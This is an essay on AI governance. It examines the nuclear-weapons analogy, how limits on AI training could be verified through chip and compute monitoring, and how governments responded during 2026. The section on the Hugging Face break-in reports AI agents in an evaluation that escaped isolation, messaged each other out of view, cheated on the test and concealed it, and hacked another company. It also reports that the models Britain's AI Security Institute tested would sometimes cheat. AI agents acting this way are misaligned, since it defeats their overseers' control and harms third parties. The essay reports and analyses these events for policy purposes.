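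Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on the nuclear comparison for AI. Cooper's case suggests that the comparison easily changes what people think a speaker has said, since many headlines presented her claim about timing as one about danger. There is no sign that it led any government to seek an agreement or to build faster. American officials already wanted to stay ahead of China, so invoking the Manhattan Project may mostly be a flattering way to describe what they would have done anyway.

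### How much has to match

Defenders of the comparison reply that it needs to hold only in the respect for which it is used. The philosopher Mary Hesse made the general point in the 1960s with a standard example from physics. Scientists learned a lot about gases by comparing their molecules to billiard balls. It didn't matter that billiard balls are coloured, because the comparison was about how they move and collide.

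*Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways but argues that the stakes of governing it are similarly high. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, uses the arms race as a warning that uncontrolled competition will spread unsafe technology faster. The Energy Department draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Maness (2026) also wants to apply nuclear lessons to keep humans accountable for AI.

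The reply works well for Cooper's argument about timing. That argument depends on only three similarities between AI and nuclear weapons: the harm could be enormous, rivals would need a long time to agree, and governments are inclined to put the problem off. It doesn't depend on who builds the technology or whether it needs uranium. But her praise for the accords depends on separating peaceful uses from dangerous ones, and in that respect AI is a poor match for nuclear technology.

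The reply does not work for a comparison that gets the nuclear side wrong. The physicists in Hesse's example knew how billiard balls behave, whereas Cooper was wrong to suggest that the bombing of Hiroshima brought about agreement. That mistake would remain even if AI resembled nuclear weapons in every other way.

A good lesson from nuclear history can be much more modest than the ones critics attack. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written for readers of a newsletter on nuclear weapons, Panda (2026) advises people who want limits on AI to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. If Washington and Beijing suddenly wanted an agreement, their negotiators would need to know what each side could check. People can follow this advice without believing that AI is like a bomb.

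## Whether limits on AI could be checked as nuclear limits are

Cooper did not say who would check that countries were keeping an AI agreement. Governments have signed treaties without inspections when they gave up little, as when they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but they would give up much more by limiting frontier AI. A country that held back a powerful model while its rival secretly trained a stronger one could lose its lead and be no safer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research institute RAND, that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can verify that others are doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise think, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether countries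 can check compliance.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

People who want checks on AI usually start from the IAEA, which calls its own checks "safeguards". A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the agency and keep accounts of how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, receives and sends out. Inspectors visit to check the accounts against the material by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record places such as the ponds where used fuel cools.

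Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so they look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes a common understanding of the term as enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. Inspectors aim to detect such a loss in time for governments to respond, which means within about a month for separated plutonium.

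The figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, but some critics think they are much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide them by about eight, which would lower the figure for plutonium to 1 kilogram.

Even the existing figure is hard to meet at a large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A one per cent measurement error there would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore relies on cameras and seals as well as material accounting.

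### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had a secret programme, with thousands of staff, to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered.

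The accounts for the declared material had been largely accurate, but Iraq had not declared the rest. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and can take dust samples that may contain traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force.

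Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the original NPT as lacking "universality and effective verification". Governments signed it anyway and strengthened the checks 27 years after it came into force. An AI agreement could also begin with imperfect checks, but a government could exploit them, as Iraq did when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme as a member of the NPT.

### Checks between rivals

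Safeguards apply mostly to countries without nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT, including the United States and China, the agency checks only "selected facilities" under voluntary agreements (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Britain's Additional Protocol (UK government, 2018) requires it to report uranium mines only if they produce for a country without nuclear weapons.

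An AI agreement would have to restrain the leading countries, so the treaties between nuclear rivals are a closer precedent than IAEA safeguards. Panda and James McKeon complain that people who draw on nuclear history often confuse the two. The IAEA checks that a civilian programme stays civilian, whereas under an arms-control treaty two governments check each other's weapons. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This was much more intrusive than anything the United States or China accepts from the IAEA.

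Politics has usually limited nuclear checks more than technology has, according to Panda and McKeon. Another RAND paper from 2025, by Boudreaux and colleagues, similarly argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Better instruments could therefore help only where governments already want an agreement.

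### Counting chips and computation

Most proposals would have inspectors watch the chips used to train AI models, because a model cannot be weighed as nuclear material can. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips, monitor large data centres and require developers to report any training run above a set amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because inspectors might well fail to find a hidden data centre.

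The most detailed text is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to accept continuous monitoring of all chip use at declared sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the treaty's technical body could not be sure what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off.

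*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would deny the most advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The threat of losing these chips would give countries a reason to join, but it would weaken if China learned to make equally good ones.

A proposal in AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, would combine electricity and chip-export data from around the world. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another. This would avoid a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a surprise inspection of another but none ever has.

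In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each could train whatever it liked but would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. This would give both countries warning without limiting either, so they might accept it sooner than a cap, but it would do less to prevent a disaster.

The arithmetic behind a compute threshold is simple. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a developer might get from a leading chip of 2023. Ten thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^18 a second. A run of 10^26 operations, the level California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier model, would then take

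10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

The run would take about 29 days with 100,000 chips and nearly eight years with 1,000. A developer who wants to finish within a few months therefore needs tens of thousands of these chips, or fewer of a faster kind.

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide. With servers and cooling, it would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The owner needs a large building, a grid connection and a way to get rid of the heat, and has to buy the chips from one of very few manufacturers. Construction also gives some warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

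From outside, however, a data centre used to train a forbidden model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records or measurements from inside to tell the difference.

A small error in the register would also matter. If the world had ten million of these chips and inspectors lost track of one per cent, the missing 100,000 could complete the run in a month. But their owner would have to bring them together or link them over long distances, which governments might notice. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank, because they are separate objects that manufacturers can number.

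### A threshold that goes out of date

The physics of plutonium does not change, so the IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram threshold for decades. A compute threshold would become outdated much faster. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated, then in two years the 10,000 chips in the example could match the result of today's 289-day run in 36 days. After four years, 1,000 chips could do it in about 45 days, and a site that small would be much harder to notice.

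Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a cap, which he would raise in steps as AI became safer. To hold capability steady, however, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would bring smaller developers under it. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed sets specific conditions for its own end, so diplomats would have little precedent for deciding when an AI limit should lapse.

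Capability also depends on how people use a model after training. Daley points out that developers can improve a reasoning model by giving it more compute for each question, without a new training run. The monitoring Baker and colleagues describe would cover any use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, whether to train models or to run them, but it would miss smaller-scale use of a powerful model.

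The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group, shares Horowitz and Kahn's objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, and calls counting and capping AI like a weapon a category error. It also suspects that China would use an agreement to slow others down while catching up. Some experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider traditional arms control unsuitable for artificial general intelligence.

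This objection is strong against any treaty that promises to hold AI at a fixed level of ability. It is weaker against a duty to report the largest training runs, because inspectors could count chips and operations without deciding whether AI is a weapon. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If the resources needed keep falling, fewer dangerous systems will fit that description.

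### Copies

Nuclear accounting works because anyone who takes a kilogram of plutonium leaves the store a kilogram short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors could confirm that a company still had its model without learning whether anyone else had it. Daley says a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model.

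Companies also publish weights deliberately, and their open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match the benchmark scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

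Benchmarks may miss some of what makes a model dangerous, and companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, a company that restricts who can use a risky new ability may gain only a few months before anyone can download something similar. That is a serious problem given Cooper's worry about terrorists and criminals.

Checks on training could still work for open-weight models, because these also come from large data centres, where inspectors could see the training runs before anyone published the weights. But the agreement would have to include China. Chesterman and Hall would accept a group of willing countries without China as a start, but that group could do nothing about the Chinese model Kimi.

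### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. Daley stresses that scientists had calculated neither number. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how much spying it could tolerate. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

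Inspecting AI data centres would raise the same problem. To check whether a company had stayed under a threshold, inspectors might want to see how many chips it had, how it had connected them and what was running on them. They could also learn how the company made its most valuable product, or which buildings were used for military work. A rival with better AI might later extract secrets from records that had seemed harmless when the company handed them over.

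Daley thinks the fear of spying could set off a vicious circle. A worried government will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring equipment could make an agreement harder to reach if it also made spying easier.

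He proposes checks that establish one fact and reveal as little else as possible. A chip might produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed below the limit without disclosing the code or data. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown the method would work across a whole treaty against a determined state.

### What inspectors could check now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips. Three depend mainly on people and need little new technology. The other three depend on equipment in or around the chips and are not yet secure enough to rely on against a state that wants to cheat.

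| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National intelligence | In use already | Other countries may not trust the findings |
| Interviews with staff | Could begin with little preparation | People may lie |
| Programmes for whistleblowers | Could begin with little preparation | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Need research and new equipment | May not show exactly what the chips are doing |
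| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need research and, in the strongest form, redesigned hardware | Both sides must trust the device |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but not to the standard required | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |

Satellite images can help with all of these. Governments could also immediately start registering new chips and requiring companies to declare their largest training runs. At present, a country has a reasonable chance of finding out that its rival is building a huge data centre, but a much poorer chance of proving what happens inside it.

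How easily a limit could be checked therefore depends heavily on the rule chosen, and Cooper did not specify one. A limit on the size of training runs would be the easiest to check from outside, though it would need constant revision. If she meant testing before release, inspectors would have to confirm that a company had deployed the same model it tested, which Baker and colleagues think is possible in principle. Testing would also fit her worry about misuse better than a limit on training would, because it could measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon. A ban on particular military uses would be even harder to check, because an army can change what a system does by changing its software.

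Rivals could develop some of the missing technology together. Soviet and American scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, while their governments were still arguing over how to check limits on testing. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for detecting explosions before governments adopted many of them in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is changing too quickly for a programme that long, and Daley recommends short cycles of testing that scientists could begin before any formal talks.

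Some of the people needed for verification are willing to start work on it. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of the options. It describes methods of varying maturity and calls for research that both countries can trust. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could provide the verification.

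Public money for testing AI is scarce. The American government's centre for testing AI had a budget of $10 million in June, which Ferguson said was slightly less than one senior researcher at a top AI company is paid.

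## Whether warnings short of a disaster have moved governments

On 21 July 2026, two weeks after Cooper's essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into another company's computers. This was the kind of warning that might let governments act before an AI Hiroshima. If such warnings can move governments, there should be some sign of it by early December. If governments act only after a crisis, as the Chatham House researchers expect, they should by then have talked a good deal but agreed to very little that binds them.

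### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, AI models that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, in a cybersecurity evaluation. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that 1,206 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages. Over 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, METR found. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told American senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to conceal it. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that effort.

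Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's agents had first found a way round their restrictions in May. Its security staff opened an investigation on 5 July, the day before Cooper's essay came out, but did not realise that the agents were exchanging messages. By 8 July the agents were doing it again.

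The immediate damage was limited. Booth pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, and found that many people were already calling the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI adopted the phrase on 26 August. The phrase fits because the agents revealed a danger without causing a catastrophe.

Some writers thought the phrase flattered the company. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objected to calling agents "rogue" because it draws attention away from the managers who designed the test and let it run.

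Their objection matters for diplomacy as well as for the courts. One of Chatham House's conditions for a crisis to produce rules is that people see a shared threat rather than one company's mistake. If OpenAI was simply careless, American law can deal with it, and Beijing has little reason to join in. But Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published research in the same week showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to achieve an objective. OpenAI may therefore have been careless with a problem that its competitors also have.

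### Investigations and bills in the United States

American officials responded mainly by investigating. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission. State attorneys general were also investigating, some jointly and those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana separately. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit". California filed its own lawsuit on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Investigations and lawsuits can change how a company behaves, but they apply existing laws.

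*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the Senate subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman declined to appear. The chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why AI companies should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told them, "These are our warning shots," and added that people might be less lucky next time.

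The senators then disagreed about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, was also worried that stricter rules would put American companies at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government which severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. He had a good point about control inside China, but it does not settle Ernst's concern, which was whether Beijing would slow down work that it considers vital to its power. Within an hour or two of hearing a warning about an American company's agents, senators were making the argument about China that has delayed American rules for years.

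Some legislators wanted to go much further. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, citing recent hackings by "rogue" models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). The break-in influenced at least how they presented the proposal. They unveiled the legislation on 23 September, the day Altman and Amodei appealed for cooperation at the UN, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

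*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a court might well decide that today's best models already do.

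Three other proposals deal with frontier AI more generally. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the newsletter Transformer explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It would require independent verification, a provision that OpenAI backed in September, according to Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*.
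- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

None of the three had become law by 4 December. Members of Congress had also introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in July. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes legislation more likely, but any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

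### American measures that came before the warning

The break-in contributed little or nothing to the American rules that already bind AI companies. In June the Trump administration temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, apparently at the president's sole discretion, as Chatham House noted. The limits were binding while they lasted, but they restricted only who could use the models, not what the models might do inside their developers' own laboratories.

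Trump also signed an executive order on AI in June. Chatham House observed that his administration's voluntary approval windows for new models would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened in a private research environment before any audit was due. Mehta (2026) concluded from the incident in *Out of Bounds* that both the laboratories' security and the government's oversight were deeply flawed.

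American states had done more. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois enacted a law in July that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will be the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session at the end of May, so it probably passed the bill well before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in. These state laws are the best evidence from 2026 that legislators will impose binding rules on AI companies without waiting for a disaster or even a widely reported warning.

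### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,171 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the American government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not say when anyone should use it. This is a more cautious request than the call for a slowdown that people often describe.

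The signatories explain that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ernst raised the same problem in the Senate, but the signatories draw the opposite conclusion from it, that the United States should start work on something all the competitors could join. Their statement is about the risk that once AI systems do most AI research, it will speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and it does not mention Hugging Face.

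Singh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. An evaluator with that access might have noticed the agents' messages in May. But the companies made the offer voluntarily and can withdraw it.

### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington

Much of the year's international activity took place just before OpenAI's disclosure. On 1 July the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, released a preliminary report after three months of work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that governments need scientific evidence to act on, but that "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late". This restates Collingridge's dilemma and gives Cooper a better argument than the one she took from nuclear history. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that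 science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

The panel wrote for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on the day Cooper's essay appeared. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Yohannes Ayalew and two colleagues, reviewed the participants' statements and found very little about how to keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Governments could not agree on human rights as a starting point, but they shared an interest in getting access to the technology.

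The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It will reconvene in New York in May 2027. An annual meeting of this size can keep a subject under discussion, but governments that mainly want more AI are unlikely to use it to negotiate limits.

China had a separate project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face reported the attack, 29 countries including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World AI Cooperation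 Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty.

Governments signed a treaty about AI in July 2026 without a disaster first, but this is weak evidence for Cooper. The published aims include no limit on what anyone may build, and Chatham House thinks China wants the organisation to counterbalance American influence. If one great power founds a body to compete with the other, that could make it harder for the two to reach an agreement. Xi Jinping did call for AI to stay under human control in his speech in Shanghai the next day, which went further than Trump had.

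The most interesting change came in September, when Xi visited Washington. On the 25th the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews explains in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) that American documents call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

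The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and it is one of the few measures of 2026 with a direct nuclear precedent. The American and Chinese governments agreed to it after a break-in that hurt hardly anyone, and in this limited respect they have done better than Washington and Moscow did.

Their reasons for agreeing are less clear. The announcement came after weeks of public calls for regulation, and a channel for "incidents" is an obvious response to an incident. But both governments spoke of the "next" exchange, so they had already held at least one. They also did not promise to restrain anything. A report from The Manila Times, which ChinaTechNews republished as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), described the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten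 humanity.

### Britain from September to November

In early September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would require the government to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The bill was drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and is similar to the British prohibition that Des Browne proposed in June. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers it alongside the American attempts at a ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government supports them.

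Timandra Harkness, a writer and broadcaster, criticised the bill in UnHerd (2026). She thought attempts to stop AI from improving itself were futile and wanted governments to make airports, power grids and other infrastructure harder to disrupt. Strong infrastructure would help against many dangers, including the attackers Cooper described, but Harkness does not explain how it would help against a system able to find weaknesses faster than engineers can repair them. A country can also strengthen its infrastructure while trying to stop AI from improving itself.

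On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted in July to attend cabinet, gave a speech at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that Britain would make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency. He also said that the AI Security Institute would publish a first view of where it wanted progress on technical standards.

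Narayan used an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example supports inspection better than it supports early action, because children had suffered in the mills for decades before Parliament acted. He also said in the speech, "Wherever new harms emerge, we have acted decisively," which describes rules made in response to harm. He did not commit the government to a particular bill on frontier AI.

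The government's own AI Security Institute argued much more forcefully for acting early. On 29 November its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and Burnham had the letter published the next day. *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’* (Self, 2026) quotes its main passages. The two directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was already happening, which is a serious concern for a government that is waiting for a clear signal.

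Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that humans must keep control of AI, and he set out four "guardrails" for countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last is that AI should be a force for good and kept out of the hands of "bad actors", which covers the misuse that had worried Cooper.

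He wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact is much more definite than anything Cooper is known to have proposed, but the Prime Minister's Office has not said whether it would be binding, and G20 agreements usually aren't. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham accepted the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. For now, he has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help and promised details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

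That offer may be worth more than the compact. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Britain cannot make the United States or China sign an agreement, but other governments may want to know what its testers find.

An attack the previous week had also given Burnham a more immediate reason to act. It had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Ministers ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to commit them to reviewing whether its rules should cover government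 services.

### What was binding

The table sorts the main developments by how far they committed anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Development | Kind | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | American limits on access to two leading models | Binding rule, temporary | National |
| June and July | American executive order and approval windows for new models | Voluntary commitment by companies | National |
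| 1 July | UN panel's preliminary report | Statement | International |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue | Statement | International |
| 16 July | Treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Binding rule, with no announced limits on AI | International |
| July | Illinois law on audits | Binding rule | National (one state) |
| July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | National |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement | International in aim |
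| September | Sobel's bill | Proposal | National |
| September | Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposal | National |
| September | Access for outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary commitment | National |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary commitment | International |
| 12 October | Narayan's speech | Statement | National |
| 29 November | AI Security Institute's letter | Statement | National |
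| 30 November | Burnham's guardrails and Manchester Compact | Proposal | International |
| 30 November | Promised amendment to the British cybersecurity bill | Proposal | National |
| By 4 December | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Proposal | National |

Only three entries on the list are binding, and none was a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Two came before it, and Illinois legislators had almost certainly passed the third before it too. After 21 July, the list contains promises and proposals but no new binding limit on frontier AI at any level.

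### Which position the pattern favours

The pattern on international rules supports those who expect a crisis to come first. Governments had a vivid warning, a UN forum, a scientific panel and a public request from many of the technology's builders. The United States and China responded by agreeing to talk. This roughly fits the narrower version of the crisis-first claim, because both sides give up almost nothing by opening a communication channel but would give up a great deal by limiting frontier AI.

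But less than five months passed between the disclosure and early December. Governments took five months to agree the conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, and Congress took well over a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Those were real disasters, so it would be surprising if a break-in with limited damage had produced a treaty faster. If Congress passes one of its bills in 2027, the break-in may later look like the start of a normal legislative process.

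The record also offers some evidence that governments can act without a crisis. The American states legislated without one, and Burnham's guardrails are aimed mostly at a danger that is still a forecast, AI systems that build their successors without human control. But he announced them days after an attack on one of his own ministries. The British government had not announced anything so specific after the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, four months earlier. Governments seem to take a warning more seriously when the damage is in their own country.

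The five months test only half of the crisis-first position, the claim that smaller warnings are not enough. Governments did not face a real disaster, so this evidence does not show that one would have produced good international rules.

### Cooper's part in it

Very little of this can be traced to Cooper. Sanders and Casar cited the hackings, and the senators held their hearing because of OpenAI. Narayan referred to the "extraordinary predictions" that companies and their employees had made in recent weeks. Burnham relied on the AI Security Institute's letter and conversations with Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

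Neither minister seems to have repeated Cooper's comparison. Burnham's published remarks mention neither Hiroshima nor nuclear weapons, and Narayan preferred the comparison with factories. The autumn's nuclear comparisons came from other people, and none was about timing. Sanders and Casar used nuclear law as a benchmark for their penalties. In comments attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, an OpenAI researcher likened self-improving AI to a runaway chain reaction, and an Anthropic employee compared AI to splitting the atom.

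Burnham's plan resembles Cooper's, but events in the months after her essay gave him plenty of reasons to reach the same conclusion without her. Both plans call for guardrails and an international agreement, with Britain as the convener, before the harm occurs. Cooper had moved to another cabinet post, so she could have argued for this in private. But Anneliese Dodds had asked for a G20 initiative in the Commons in July, Krasodomski had urged one too, and the word "guardrails" was already in wide use. Burnham, who took office two weeks after Cooper's essay, told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office.
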